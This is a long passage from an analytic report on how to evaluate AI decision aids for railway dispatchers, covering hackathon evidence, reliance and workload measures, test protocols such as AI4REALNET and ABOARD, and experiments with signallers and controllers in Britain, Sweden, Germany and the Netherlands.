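Dispatchers' comments are valuable too, but they are evidence only of what dispatchers say they need. Dispatchers who ask for more information on the screen may not look at it when they have five conflicts to resolve.

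ÖBB tells staff who submit a challenge that its hackathon team will help them shape it so that participants can solve it at the event. This is sensible planning, but the hardest parts of a dispatching problem may never reach the participants. A finished prototype is therefore weaker evidence that the original problem was easy.

### Why a good demonstration proves little

To measure a new tool's effect on workload, researchers need to know how dispatchers manage without it. Hackathons normally lack this baseline. If a dispatcher resolves a disruption in three minutes during a demonstration, nobody knows whether it would have taken two minutes or five without the tool.

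Demonstrations are also very short. The Bern programme allowed 90 minutes for all the final pitches, or just over four minutes for each of the 21 teams. If a program gives wrong advice once in 20 times and a pitch shows three recommendations, the chance that all three are right is 0.95³, or about 86 per cent. In most such pitches, nobody could observe over-reliance, because there would be no wrong advice to accept. Presenters also choose their own scenarios, and they have little reason to pick one in which their program fails. Effects such as loss of skill take far longer to appear than a hackathon lasts.

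Hackathon teams also have to impress a jury. The Bern event scheduled pitch training for them. At AI on Track, Alstom was one of the sponsors that set the challenges, and it had a representative on the jury. Railway PRO reports that an AI scheduling project won an earlier event, Hack2Rail, where two European Commission officials co-chaired the nine-member jury. Such a jury can judge from a pitch whether an idea is promising or fits transport policy, but not whether dispatchers would notice the program's mistakes.

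Organisers often make stronger claims than their events can support. Rail-Flow's *When rail meets AI* says it will explain what a two-and-a-half-hour hackathon "proved" about the future of rail freight. Eight teams in Frankfurt worked on four problems, including sorting emails. Rail-Flow's *Events & Recaps* adds that many participants had little experience with AI, which suggests that such people can build a prototype in an afternoon with current AI tools. But as prototypes get easier to build, a working one becomes weaker evidence that the idea behind it is sound.

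A competition with several stages can measure more. IEN Europe's *Westermo and Eviden win DB InfraGO Rail Data Transfer Challenge* describes a challenge on wireless data transfer that received 19 entries. DB InfraGO selected five teams to refine their ideas with its experts, then tested three systems on site under comparable railway conditions. Engineers can measure a radio link's performance directly, but a similar final for dispatching assistants would also need dispatchers to work through the same disruptions with each system.

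### The case for early contact

Defenders of hackathons can reply that the events are meant to keep developers from spending years on something useless. Early contact with dispatchers is an inexpensive way to do that. Mancuso, Tancredi and Presta (2025), in *Designing the Interaction With Intelligent Decision Support Systems in Control Rooms*, argue that interaction design has not kept pace with the systems themselves. Erik Nygren, president of the Flatland Association, writes in the OpenRail Association's report that open source must be accessible to developers and also to experts who know the railway's practical problems. Rail-Flow likewise credits its event's success mainly to the dispatchers, planners and logistics managers who took part, and less to the software tools.

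A hackathon prototype takes little work to build. Based on the figures for Bern, each team had about eight people and each prototype took roughly 100 hours of scheduled work. A dispatcher shown an early sketch of ADA-PMB might have objected within minutes to seeing the advice and the trains in separate windows.

This argument works best for ruling out bad designs. If a dispatcher says they would be on the phone when a message appears, the developers have a good reason to change the design. If the dispatcher says the tool looks useful, the developers learn much less, because the dispatcher may just be polite about a colleague's prototype, and people find it hard to predict how they would behave under stress.

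The benefit also depends on dispatchers attending. The developers at the AI Nights watched control-centre staff at work before choosing their projects. Hack4Rail is open to all employees of the participating railways, but they have to clear their absence with their managers. That may be harder for dispatchers than for software developers, because a colleague has to cover a dispatcher's shifts.

### What organisers should record

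ÖBB's summary of the earlier event sets out the background, task and intended effect of a challenge. In Bern, the OpenRail Association (2025) provided shared storage for data, results and presentations, and offered help with publishing the code. For a dispatching challenge, organisers should also record:

- the original brief, and any changes the team made to it;
- the data the team received, what it asked for and did not get, and what it made up instead;
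- how many working dispatchers took part, for how long, and whether they had helped to write the brief;
- what dispatchers did when they tried the prototype, where they got stuck and what they objected to;
- how the prototype handled at least one scenario that the organisers chose, in which the program lacked an important fact;
- which parts of the prototype worked and which were only mocked up;
- how much of the code existed beforehand, and how much an AI tool wrote;
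- the jury's members, criteria and scores, and any links to sponsors;
- what became of every project, including those that won nothing.

Mock-ups can easily mislead a jury. OpenRail Playground's *PopUpSim* documents a simulator that a team began at the 2024 hackathon in Berlin for planning the conversion of freight wagons to automatic couplers. Its screens can show stored sample results when the simulator is not running. This lets visitors try it without installing anything, but a jury should know whether the results it sees are stored samples or come from the running simulator.

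PopUpSim also shows why organisers should follow projects for more than a year. It won third prize in Berlin at the start of October 2024, and a new team later took it over. The new team presented a first usable version on 17 December 2025, more than 14 months after the hackathon. Readers can learn little about the usual outcome from one such success unless organisers also report how many other projects stopped.

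Organisers could collect some of this evidence without making the event longer. In Bern, pitch training began at 16:00 on the second day. A dispatching team could use that time to let a dispatcher try its prototype, and would still have three hours the next morning to fix the worst problems. One dispatcher's trial would not measure workload, but the team could publish the problems it found so that the next team does not have to rediscover them.

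## What should be measured when a dispatcher works with an AI?

Testers need to measure how the dispatcher does alone, how the AI system does alone, and how the two do together on the same set of disruptions. Otherwise they can't tell whether the AI helped or whether the dispatcher added anything. *The Competence Shadow* (2026), a theoretical paper on AI assistance for safety engineers, derives "non-degradation conditions" that determine when such assistance is safe to deploy. In a control room, the minimum condition would be that dispatchers do no worse with the AI than without it.

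Shorter delays are not enough to show that a dispatcher and an AI work well together. Trains may run on time even though the dispatcher has stopped checking the AI's advice, and the problem shows up only when that advice is wrong.

### Traffic outcome

Railways usually measure total delay, cancellations and the share of punctual trains, all of which a simulator can calculate automatically. The share of punctual trains depends on a threshold and does not reflect changes in delay beyond it. RailNetEurope's *Commonly applicable RFC KPIs* (2025) reports that 38 per cent of trains entering one European freight corridor in 2024 were no more than 30 minutes late, and 34 per cent were no more than 15 minutes late. The other 62 per cent were more than half an hour late, and an AI system that cut one of those trains' delays from three hours to one would leave both figures unchanged.

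Total delay would register the improvement, but it also depends on luck, because a poor decision can turn out well.

### Decision quality

In the earlier example of the freight train with the failing locomotive, a tester who judged single runs by their outcome would usually prefer the worse decision. Letting the train go first adds 18 penalty points, while holding it adds about 20 on average once the 6 per cent risk of a stall is included. But in 94 of 100 simulated runs, the held train restarts normally and holding it adds 4 fewer points than letting it go first.

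Testers should therefore judge a decision by what the dispatcher could have known at the time. They can simulate each option many times and subtract the best option's average penalty from the chosen option's. The difference, which researchers call regret, is 2 points in this example. A right-or-wrong score would treat this mistake the same as one with a regret of 200 points.

Regret includes only the costs built into the model, so experienced staff also need to judge the decisions. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) assesses AI agents with the regulator-certified simulator curriculum that British trainee controllers must pass, and expert instructors help grade them. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026) combines automatic measures with review by qualified controllers, who can replay a run, inspect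 the agent's planned manoeuvres and take over individual aircraft.

A railway could ask the instructors who train its dispatchers to do the same. They might mark down a good plan because it is unfamiliar, or be lenient with a colleague. At least two instructors should grade each recording without knowing whether an AI was involved, and the testers should report how often the instructors agreed.

### Reliance

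Two ratios describe how dispatchers handle recommendations:

over-reliance = wrong recommendations accepted ÷ wrong recommendations given

under-reliance = right recommendations rejected ÷ right recommendations given

Suppose the AI gives 100 recommendations, 80 of them right. Dispatcher A accepts 75 of the right ones and 15 of the 20 wrong ones. A makes the right choice in the 5 cases where A rejects wrong advice, but the wrong choice in the 5 where A rejects right advice. Dispatcher B accepts all 80 right recommendations and 10 of the wrong ones, and finds the right answer in the other 10 cases.

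| | Dispatcher A | Dispatcher B |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | 90% | 90% |
| Over-reliance | 15 ÷ 20 = 75% | 10 ÷ 20 = 50% |
| Under-reliance | 5 ÷ 80 = 6.25% | 0 ÷ 80 = 0% |
| Right decisions | 75 + 5 = 80 | 80 + 10 = 90 |

Dispatcher A is right 80 times, no better than the AI alone. Dispatcher B accepts the AI's advice just as often but is right 90 times, so a railway that records only how often its dispatchers accept advice could not tell the two apart.

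*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) uses a more optimistic calculation. It counts a failure only when the person and the AI both miss the same hazard, and it multiplies their error rates. If the person finds 80 per cent of hazards and the AI finds 60 per cent, both miss 0.2 × 0.4 = 8 per cent. If dispatcher A were right 80 per cent of the time alone, this method would predict only 4 wrong decisions in 100 with the AI's help, but A made 20. The method assumes that the errors are independent, yet someone who has just read a wrong recommendation is more likely to make the same mistake. The method also suits hazard warnings better than dispatching. A team can act on every warning that either member raises, but if the dispatcher wants to send the freight train on and the AI recommends holding it, someone has to choose between the two.

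*HAS-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for teams of people and AI agents, includes a "rescue rate", the share of tasks that the AI fails alone but that succeed once a person takes part. Dispatcher A rescued 5 of 20, or 25 per cent. The rescue rate does not count the 5 correct AI decisions that A spoiled. *HAS-Bench* also rates whether the agent uses the feedback people give it. In the freight train example, testers could check whether the plan changes after the dispatcher enters the loss of power.

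The two reliance ratios need some adapting for other ways of sharing the work. Under supervised automation, testers can measure the share of the program's wrong actions that the supervisor left uncorrected. With a tool that presents evidence, they can record the dispatcher's choice before and after seeing the evidence, then count changes from wrong to right and from right to wrong. However, asking for a first choice makes people think for themselves, so the tool may do better in the test than in daily use.

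Neither ratio covers conflicts that the program failed to report, so testers have to count separately how many of those the dispatcher also missed. Over-reliance is also hard to estimate when the program is rarely wrong. If it is right 95 per cent of the time and gives 20 recommendations in a session, the dispatcher sees only one wrong recommendation on average.

### Situation awareness

The best-known test of situation awareness is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which the American engineer Mica Endsley introduced in the late 1980s. Testers stop the simulation without warning, blank the screens and ask questions at three levels. For the freight train and the express, they could ask:

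- what is happening: which section is the freight train in?
- what it means: is there anywhere for the express to overtake after this loop?
- what comes next: when will the express catch up?

Evaluators compare the answers with the simulator's records and calculate the percentage correct at each level. They should keep the levels separate, because a dispatcher may know the position of every train and still overlook a conflict.

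The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) blanks the screens while dispatchers answer questions, so it partly tests memory. A dispatcher who knows exactly where to look may not need to remember a train's position. The questions also show participants what the testers consider important, so they may pay more attention to it afterwards. An alternative, the Situation Present Assessment Method, leaves the screens on and measures how long people take to answer. But a dispatcher may answer slowly because of a phone call, so response time reflects workload as well as awareness.

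A dispatcher who works with an AI also needs to know what the AI is doing. The Federal Railroad Administration's *User-Centered Design for Railroad Automation* presents the Automation Awareness Assistant, a screen concept meant to make operators more aware of automated functions. To test such a screen, researchers could ask dispatchers what the program will do next with the freight train and whether it has any data on the locomotive's condition. A dispatcher could answer every question about the traffic correctly without knowing whether the program has that data.

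### Workload

NASA's Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) is a questionnaire that participants usually complete after a session. They rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration from 0 to 100. A high score means a heavy load, so the performance scale runs from good to poor. In the original version, participants also compare the scales in 15 pairs, and a scale gets more weight the more often they choose it. Many researchers skip this step and average the six ratings, so ratings of 80, 10, 90, 40, 70 and 40 give a score of 55.

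Shorter versions can omit the scale that matters most. *A Systems Engineering Framework for Vision-Language-Enabled UAV Triage and Disaster Response* (2026) reports only mental demand, effort and frustration, although it describes drone triage as work that requires quick decisions under time pressure. In the example above, those three scales average 63, which leaves out the highest rating, 90 for time pressure.

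People also use the scales differently. In *Formulating Reinforcement Learning for Human-Robot Collaboration through Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026), average workload ranged from about 56 to 65 across three agents, while the spread between participants was 9 to 14 points. It is therefore better to have each dispatcher work both with and without the AI, in varying order, and compare that person's two scores.

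A single rating at the end of a session can also hide a dangerous peak. If the load is 30 for 110 minutes and 95 for 10 minutes, the average is only about 35. Rail researchers developed the nine-point Integrated Workload Scale to let signallers rate their load repeatedly during a session. Repeated ratings capture peaks, but each one adds an interruption.

A lower workload score is not always an improvement, because underload carries the risk Pachl described after Bad Aibling. If the score falls from 70 to 40 and the dispatcher still answers questions about the traffic correctly, the AI has probably made the job easier, but if the answers get worse, the dispatcher may have stopped following the trains.

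### Trust

Researchers usually measure trust by asking people how much they agree with statements such as "I trust the AI". The same 2026 study on human-robot collaboration used a scale from 1 to 5 and included negative statements, for example that the AI is likely to malfunction.

A high trust score is good only if the AI is trustworthy. Dispatcher A, who accepted three quarters of the wrong advice, might well give the AI the highest score. How much people say they trust an AI may also differ from how much they rely on it when they are busy.

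A single trust score also hides differences between situations. *Trustworthy AI* (2025), a study of British air traffic controllers and their instructors, uses the term "trust contours" for the way controllers continually adjust their trust to local conditions and past experience. A dispatcher might trust a program's advice on routine overtaking but not on a faulty locomotive. Testers can ask how often the dispatcher expects the advice to be right in each situation and compare the answers with how often it was right.

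Suppose a dispatcher expects an AI program to be right 90 per cent of the time, both in routine cases and in cases with a reported engine fault. The program is actually right in 95 per cent of routine cases and 50 per cent of engine-fault cases. If nine cases in ten are routine and the rest involve engine faults, it is right 90.5 per cent of the time overall. The dispatcher's expectation is close to the program's overall accuracy, but it is 40 percentage points too high for engine-fault cases.

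*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) measures expertise, trust and willingness to delegate before the task, and treats cognitive load, engagement and understanding as results of the task. Measuring trust beforehand matters because a dispatcher who distrusts a program at the end of a trial may have distrusted it from the start.

### Learning and skill

To find out what dispatchers have learned, testers have to switch the AI off. They can compare how dispatchers perform before they start using the AI and some months later, using unfamiliar scenarios of similar difficulty. They also need a comparison group that kept working without the AI, because people improve with experience anyway.

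Suppose one group of dispatchers uses the AI and another doesn't, and both initially make 80 right decisions out of 100. Six months later, the group that used the AI makes 74 without it, while the other group makes 81. The estimated loss of skill is 7 decisions per 100, because the first group got worse by 6 while the other improved by 1. A test with the AI switched on could miss this loss, since the first group might make 90 right decisions with it in the same month.

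Testers can also check what dispatchers have learned about the AI by showing them new cases and asking whether its advice will be right. The test needs both cases where the AI is right and cases where it is wrong. If the AI is right in 95 of 100 cases, a dispatcher who always answers "right" will score 95 per cent without understanding anything about it.

### Recovery after a fault

Recovery measures include how long the dispatcher takes to notice the fault, identify it correctly and regain control, and how long traffic takes to return to normal. The signaller at Bad Aibling quickly noticed that the signal would not clear but misjudged the reason, so he would have scored well on a test that recorded only the time to notice.

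Researchers can also add up the disruption over the whole recovery. If one system's failure makes 12 additional trains late for 20 minutes, the total is 240 train-minutes. If another system's failure makes 5 additional trains late for an hour, the total is 300, even though fewer trains are late at its peak. Researchers need a run without the fault to compare with both totals, since traffic may return to normal because the rush hour has ended.

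A dispatcher or signaller who skips the required checks gets traffic moving sooner, so measuring only speed can reward recklessness. Testers also have to count unsafe actions, such as authorising a train past a signal at stop without first establishing that the line is clear.

### AI4REALNET's test protocol

*Towards an AI assistant for power grid operators* (2020) noted that no standard protocol existed for testing such assistants. It suggested shared tasks of increasing difficulty, with checks for over-reliance and loss of skill. The AI4REALNET project has since written such a protocol, a test plan with 62 indicators and 12 scenarios (deliverable D4.1). AI4REALNET's *Evaluation and test protocols* organises the evaluation into two validation campaigns. The indicators build on those in the project's earlier *Holistic framework for AI in critical network infrastructures*, which also sets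 out its use cases.

CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation* lists three subjects for the protocol. The railway measures in the last column are examples of how these subjects apply to dispatching.

| Subject | Question for a railway | Possible measures |
|---|---|---|
| Technical performance and scalability | Does the program still find good plans as traffic grows? | Total delay, share of trains that arrive, computing time with 50 and 500 trains |
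| Robustness and safety | What happens when equipment fails or data are false? | Added delay, deadlocks, time until traffic recovers |
| Balance between AI and human | Can the dispatcher contribute in time? | Over-reliance, workload, minutes left before the last time to decide |

What to measure about the dispatcher depends on how they share the work with the AI. In joint decision-making, testers can look at how often each corrects the other. Under supervised automation, the useful measures are how long the supervisor takes to notice a wrong setting and whether the new setting fixes the problem without delaying other trains.

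The project tests robustness with perturbation agents, which are programs that imitate cyberattacks and equipment failures. Robustness is how well the system performs during a disturbance, and resilience is how well it recovers afterwards. Suppose 10 trains are normally late. When a perturbation agent falsifies position reports, the number rises to 14, and it returns to 10 half an hour after the attack ends. The four additional late trains measure robustness, and the half-hour measures resilience. According to CORDIS, the project's recovery measures complement the concept of robustness in the EU AI Act.

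The protocol assesses workload, trust and user experience through InteractiveAI, a platform on which developers can build an assistant's screens and connect AI modules. The French research institute IRT SystemX developed the platform with Dassault Aviation, Orange, the power-grid operator RTE and the railway company SNCF, according to the institute's *Revolutionizing the supervision and control of critical systems* (2025). AI4REALNET uses it for what Leyli-abadi and colleagues call hypervision, which brings information from many screens into one and organises it around tasks instead of alarms.

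The shared platform makes it easier to run similar studies in three industries, but it can also distort a comparison between working with and without the AI. If dispatchers use their old screens when working without the AI and InteractiveAI when working with it, any improvement might come from the better screen. A fair comparison would include a third condition in which dispatchers use InteractiveAI's screen without recommendations.

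Some of the project's requirements come from the Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI), a European Commission questionnaire for organisations to assess their own AI systems. Leyli-abadi and colleagues turn its questions into design requirements and then into measures. For example, a question about excessive reliance on AI could become a requirement that dispatchers reject most wrong advice, and then a limit on the over-reliance ratio.

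The project also intends to measure co-learning and long-term effects on people. It is due to end on 31 March 2027, according to the AI-on-Demand Platform's *AI4REALNET*, so it has little time left to observe a slow loss of skill.

### ABOARD

The research company Charles River Analytics developed a framework called Assessment for Better Operator-AI-centered Research and Development (ABOARD) for the US Federal Railroad Administration, under a one-year contract completed in July 2025. In *How one R&D firm aims to make human-AI systems testing more effective* (Dean, 2025), Mandy Warren, who led the work, said that developers sometimes do not test how an algorithm works with its users until operational trials, when it is often too late to make significant changes.

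ABOARD is meant to help developers run these tests earlier. Charles River Analytics' *Improving railroad safety through human-centric AI testing and evaluation* quotes Warren's advice to derive the measures while writing the requirements. A dispatching team could start by requiring that a dispatcher have time to reject a recommendation. In the freight train example, the dispatcher has to decide by 10:07. If checking the recommendation takes two minutes, the program must display it by 10:05, and developers can test that before finishing the algorithm.

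The company worked with a locomotive engineer (train driver) and experts on human-AI teaming, and used the simulation environment of the Volpe Center, a US government transport research centre. Charles River Analytics' *ABOARD* describes the planned result as a concept for a simulation testbed that developers can use themselves. Warren wants developers to be able to test without a permanent human-factors specialist, because this kind of testing still takes a lot of manual work.

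Warren usually begins with a simulation that compares how well people and a program recognise the same things. This works for a camera that detects obstacles on the track, because the correct answer is known. It is harder to use for dispatching, because the best order of trains depends on priorities and later events. Most of Warren's examples concern train operation, so dispatchers would need their own tasks and measures.

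ABOARD is also unfinished. Warren told Dean that further development depends on new funding. The company is working on a related project for the US Air Force.

### Do long lists of indicators help?

A long list of measures makes it harder to hide a disadvantage. A developer who reports only delay can leave out that dispatchers had no time to check the plans. Stroeve, Kirwan and Everdij (2026), in *Development of a Holistic Assessment Framework for the Design of AI-Based Automation*, therefore assess ten areas, including safety, security, human factors, liability and environmental effects. They assess selected critical scenarios and include uncertainty and trade-offs between the areas.

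With many indicators, some will look good by chance. Suppose an AI makes no difference, and each of 62 independent indicators has a 5 per cent chance of showing a false improvement. On average about three will do so, and the chance of at least one is 96 per cent (1 − 0.95⁶²). The real figures would differ, because a railway trial would use only some of AI4REALNET's indicators and many of them are related. But a developer could still easily find a favourable result to publicise.

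An averaged score can also remain high when dispatchers accept most of a system's dangerous advice, if the system scores well on delay, computing time and user satisfaction. Researchers can use the full list of measures to understand how a system works, but the decision to stop a trial should depend on a few indicators that good results elsewhere cannot offset.

Such an indicator has to correspond to a specific way in which the system could do harm, and the test has to give that harm a chance to occur. Because the interlocking prevents collisions in normal operation, their absence proves nothing about the AI. For a dispatching assistant, a short list could consist of:

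- over-reliance on wrong advice that would have serious consequences;
- the difference between dispatchers with and without the AI in the hardest scenarios, so that many easy cases cannot hide a few very bad ones;
- the time until dispatchers notice that the AI is working with false or outdated data;
- unsafe authorisations during degraded operation;
- performance without the AI after months of using it.

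The railway should set a limit for each measure before the trial and have someone other than the developer approve it. Otherwise people may be tempted to decide afterwards that 30 per cent over-reliance was acceptable. The limits also have to allow for the small number of trials. If dispatchers make no unsafe authorisations in 30 independent trials, the true rate could still be almost one in ten (at 95 per cent confidence). No railway would accept that rate for an action that can put two trains on the same track.

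## What have studies with dispatchers and other operators found?

Few experiments have measured how automated systems affect working dispatchers or signallers, and their groups have been small. British and Swedish staff reported a lower workload when software took over part of their job, but Dutch staff reported a higher one because automation on the trains created new tasks in the control room. None of these rail experiments measured how often people accept wrong advice. The closest evidence on that comes from volunteers who decided whether to land a simulated probe on Mars.

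### Signallers and automatic route setting

Many British signalling centres use automatic route setting, in which a program sets routes from the timetable and the signaller supervises it. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2015), in *Impact of Automation*, compared three levels of automation in a simulator. Signallers set every route themselves at the lowest level, trains followed predefined paths at the middle level, and the program set the routes at the highest. The signallers' workload fell as automation increased, both in normal traffic and during disruptions, and their performance varied least at the highest level. The middle level brought much of the benefit and would be cheaper and simpler to introduce than the highest.

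In *Understanding Is Key* (2018), the same researchers observed experienced signallers in four signalling centres for 90 minutes each and compared what they did with how much they said they trusted the automation. Even at very similar workstations, some signallers stepped in far more often than others. The signallers' trust depended most on how well they understood the automation, whereas laboratory studies had mostly found that trust depends on how reliable and competent a system is.

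An observational study cannot show whether signallers trust the program because they understand it or learned more about it because they trusted it enough to use it. The program also followed fixed rules that a signaller could learn over the years, which would be much harder with a neural network.

Swedish researchers Kauppi, Wikström and colleagues (2006) tried to make the automation easier to predict. In *Future Train Traffic Control*, they describe "control by replanning", in which the controller changes the plan on an electronic time-distance diagram and the automation carries it out without altering it. The controller therefore doesn't have to guess what the automation will do next, but still has to work out how to resolve each conflict.

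### Four Swedish dispatchers with a decision aid

The most direct recent test of a decision aid for dispatchers also comes from Sweden. *Real Time Intelligence* (2026), a collection of posters from the EU's rail research partnership, Europe's Rail, includes an experiment by the transport research institute VTI and the infrastructure manager Trafikverket. They tested a tool for "order management" when the infrastructure fails. The team wants to add a screen for train drivers, so the orders are probably instructions to drivers rather than the sequence of trains.

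Four dispatchers each worked through two simulated two-hour disruptions, one with the tool and one without. They rated their workload during the session, and experts assessed their performance. With the tool, the dispatchers had less work managing orders and performed better, and they found it very easy to use. The researchers also tried to measure stress through heart rate, but the monitor gave unrealistic readings.

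Four dispatchers are too few to establish that the tool lowers workload. If it made no difference and each dispatcher were equally likely to report a higher or a lower workload, the chance of all four reporting a lower one would be 1 in 16 (0.5⁴). The scenarios also included both major and minor disruptions, so a dispatcher who had the tool in the minor one and worked without it in the major one might report a lower workload only because the disruption was smaller. Still, the result agrees with the British experiment, where the software also took over a well-defined task that staff would otherwise have done by hand.

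Other demonstrations in the same collection involved operators but made no comparison. Hitachi trained selected users for a day on a tool for managing disruptions, and on the second day they used it to respond to alarms in an emulated control room. The developers report that the operators received the right information and instructions. They conclude that such a tool moves operators from chaotic manual calculation to expert judgement and supervision. To support that conclusion, they would have needed to observe the same operators handling the same alarms without the tool.

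### One dispatcher and an optimiser

*Evaluation of dispatching algorithms in a railway lab under realistic conditions* (Liebhold, 2024) describes tests at RWTH Aachen University in which a person and a program handled the same disturbances. The university's railway signalling laboratory runs trains in real time, which makes its tests more realistic than a pure computer simulation and cheaper than a trial on a real line. Liebhold extended the laboratory's control software so that it could drive trains and set routes automatically from a timetable. The software sent the current traffic situation to OptDis, an optimisation program, and carried out the measures OptDis sent back.

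An experienced dispatcher then managed each disturbance by hand. The results suggest that automated dispatching has significant benefits in very complex situations that need quick decisions. This is plausible because a program can compare many more combinations in a minute than a person can.

However, a test with only one dispatcher can't show how much of the difference came from that particular person. Suppose the total delay in one scenario is 50 minutes with the optimiser, and experienced dispatchers typically produce between 40 and 60. The optimiser could then look up to 10 minutes better or worse than people, depending on which dispatcher was tested. The laboratory software also carried out the optimiser's measures directly, whereas German dispatchers still have to phone signallers about each change.

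The dispatcher and OptDis worked separately. If OptDis is better in complex situations, a dispatcher might do well to follow its advice then, but would also have the least time to check it. A third set of runs, in which the dispatcher could accept or reject OptDis's proposals, would have tested whether its advice helps in those situations.

### More work in a Dutch control room

A larger experiment, in the Utrecht simulator of the Dutch infrastructure manager ProRail, tested automatic train operation rather than AI dispatching advice. Each train accelerated and braked by itself while the driver monitored it and stood ready to take over. The experiment still shows what can happen in a control room when a railway automates a different part of the system.

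*ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report* (Dressler, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026) describes seven teams that ran the traffic between Hoofddorp and Weesp, a stretch that includes Schiphol Airport station. Each team had two traffic controllers, one network controller and one train driver. Dutch traffic controllers set routes and speak to drivers, much as signallers do. Network controllers reroute, replan and cancel trains across several areas, so their work is closer to a dispatcher's.

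In the morning, the teams ran two scenarios with present-day trains. In the first, several trains were between 6 and 10 minutes late. In the second, a police operation held a train at Schiphol and a switch failed at another station. After lunch and brief training, the teams repeated both scenarios with automated trains only. They rated their workload on a seven-point scale after each session.

| Role | Delays, today's trains | Delays, automated trains | Disruption, today's trains | Disruption, automated trains |
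|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic controllers | 2.8 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| Network controllers | 2.2 | 3.3 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| Train drivers | 3.3 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.2 |

Control-room staff had a higher workload with automated trains, both overall and in the delay scenario. Their workload rose less in the disruption scenario, and that rise could easily be due to chance.

The extra work came from a mismatch between the automated trains and the way Dutch control rooms operate. Suppose a train is seven minutes late. Today, the traffic controller postpones when its route will be set, without changing the planned times. An automated train bases its speed on the planned times, so someone has to change the plan. In the experiment, this task moved to the network controller, who had to adjust the late train's path in a traffic management system that neither detected conflicts between trains nor suggested solutions.

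In effect, the Dutch teams had to control traffic by replanning, as in the Swedish approach, but with tools and job descriptions from the older way of working. Observers and participants noticed more communication between traffic and network controllers, although the researchers did not analyse the telephone logs. The traffic and network controllers concluded that they could not accept the system in its current form for real operation.

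### How far the Dutch result can be trusted

The order of the sessions makes the rise in workload more credible. All the teams worked with the automated trains in the afternoon, when they already knew the scenarios, and they said knowing them made the work easier. Familiarity should therefore have lowered the afternoon workload ratings, but the control-room staff's ratings went up.

Other weaknesses could have exaggerated the rise. Only 5 of the 13 traffic controllers and none of the network controllers knew the area. The simulator had software faults, and participants had little time to practise the new functions. Some ratings were also missing. In the delay scenario, 24 people rated the morning session but only 16 rated the afternoon session. If people who found the afternoon easy were less likely to fill in the form, the afternoon average would be too high.

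Technical problems interrupted some runs, so the researchers did not analyse how well the operators or the trains performed, and it is unknown whether the extra work improved punctuality. Participants thought automated trains might help the control room by reliably trying to make up delays and by having more accurate predicted arrival times.

Trust in automation fell from 3.5 to 3.2 on a five-point scale between the start and end of the day. This is a small drop, and faults in the simulator might explain it.

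Published accounts of the experiment differ in tone. In the summary of *Best practices report from mainline capacity assessment*, Aoun, Sehic and colleagues (2026) write that operators generally recognise the benefits of automated trains, including support for traffic management, and list workload and trust among the challenges. Dressler and colleagues report that the control-room staff saw very little benefit. Someone who read only the summary by Aoun and colleagues would not expect staff to have rejected the system. The accounts also differ on the number of participants. Europe's Rail gives 28 operators, while Dressler and colleagues count 26, probably because a simulation expert filled in for two who were missing.

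### What the Dutch controllers knew that the plan did not contain

In the discussions afterwards, traffic controllers described errors they regularly find in official plans. A plan may assume that a train runs at 100 kilometres per hour when its vehicles are limited to 80. Nobody can say exactly how long a movable bridge will stay open for ships. The controllers wondered how automated trains would cope with such cases.

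The failing locomotive in the freight train example poses the same difficulty. A rescheduling program that relies on the plan would predict that the slow train will clear a junction earlier than it does, and might send another train towards the junction. A train takes 30 minutes to cover 40 kilometres at 80 kilometres per hour and 24 minutes at 100, so the forecast would be wrong by six minutes. An experienced controller may know from the previous day that the train is slow. The Dutch experiment did not include such errors, so it could not show whether controllers notice them in time when the trains are automated.

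There was also a mismatch in timing, because automated trains follow plans to the second but Dutch traffic control plans in whole minutes. Developers can easily overlook such differences when they test a program alone, because they can give it data in whatever format it needs.

In a separate technical demonstration, ProRail and Delft University of Technology connected the same simulation environment to a program that might reduce the extra work. According to Europe's Rail, the program detects when two trains' planned paths would conflict and adds timing points so that one of them slows down early. If changing speeds is not enough, it passes the conflict to the traffic management system. In one scenario that Aoun and colleagues describe, moving a train to another arrival track at Schiphol resolved such a conflict. The teams in the workload experiment did not have the program. Repeating the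 experiment with it would show whether the workload rose because of automated trains in general or because nothing in the control room supported the replanning those trains required.

The researchers consider the result intermediate. They put the technology at level 5 of the usual nine-level readiness scale, but estimate its readiness for use by control-room staff at only about level 3. The developers had already decided much of how the system worked before these operators first tried it.

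### A dispatching method that people have not yet tried

Schneider's dispatching method for major disruptions, which appeared earlier as an example of repeatable testing, was joint work with six colleagues. Ließner, Renold and colleagues (2026), in *Governed negotiation for human-centric disruption-aware railway dispatching in flatland*, set out three parts:

- trains negotiate reservations for the track they will need in the near future;
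- fixed rules settle any conflict between them, and guarantee that no train has to give way for ever;
- a "governance" layer allows dispatchers to change the settings within limits and records each change.

The team tested the method in five Flatland scenarios. A simple baseline ended in deadlock in all five, with no trains getting through in four and only 1.5 per cent in the fifth. With negotiation, every train got through without deadlock, whether or not the governance layer was on.

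This is good evidence that the reservations and the waiting guarantee prevent deadlocks in these scenarios. In the four hardest, the team also replaced the method's ranking of trains with a first-come, first-served rule. Traffic still flowed and the last train arrived sooner, so the ranking mattered much less than the reservations. The comparison with the baseline is not very demanding, though, because the baseline failed in every scenario. A planner like the one that won the 2020 Flatland competition would have been a tougher comparison.

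The experiment provides less evidence about the governance layer, the part intended for dispatchers, because negotiation alone resolved every scenario and left no deadlocks for the layer to prevent. The layer could affect only secondary results, such as how soon the last train arrived. The team also varied the limit on how long a train may be passed over and found a steady trade-off between efficiency and fairness. A dispatcher who shortens the wait for one neglected train therefore increases the total time for the traffic. The experiment did not test whether dispatchers would understand that trade-off under pressure or choose sensible settings. Ließner and colleagues state that their evidence includes no user study, no real signalling and no measured effect on people.

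The AI4REALNET project has likewise published more about its designs than about their effects on dispatchers. The project report on CORDIS, which covers work up to September 2025, lists simulators ready for human participants but no results from them. In *A Methodical Approach to AI-Supported Human Learning in Complex Task Environments*, Hamouche, Dettling and colleagues (2026) propose ways an AI system could help operators learn, such as replaying a conflict to show which warning signs the operator looked at, or comparing the operator's forecast with what happened. They base the proposal on theories of learning and situation awareness and say the evaluation studies are still to come.

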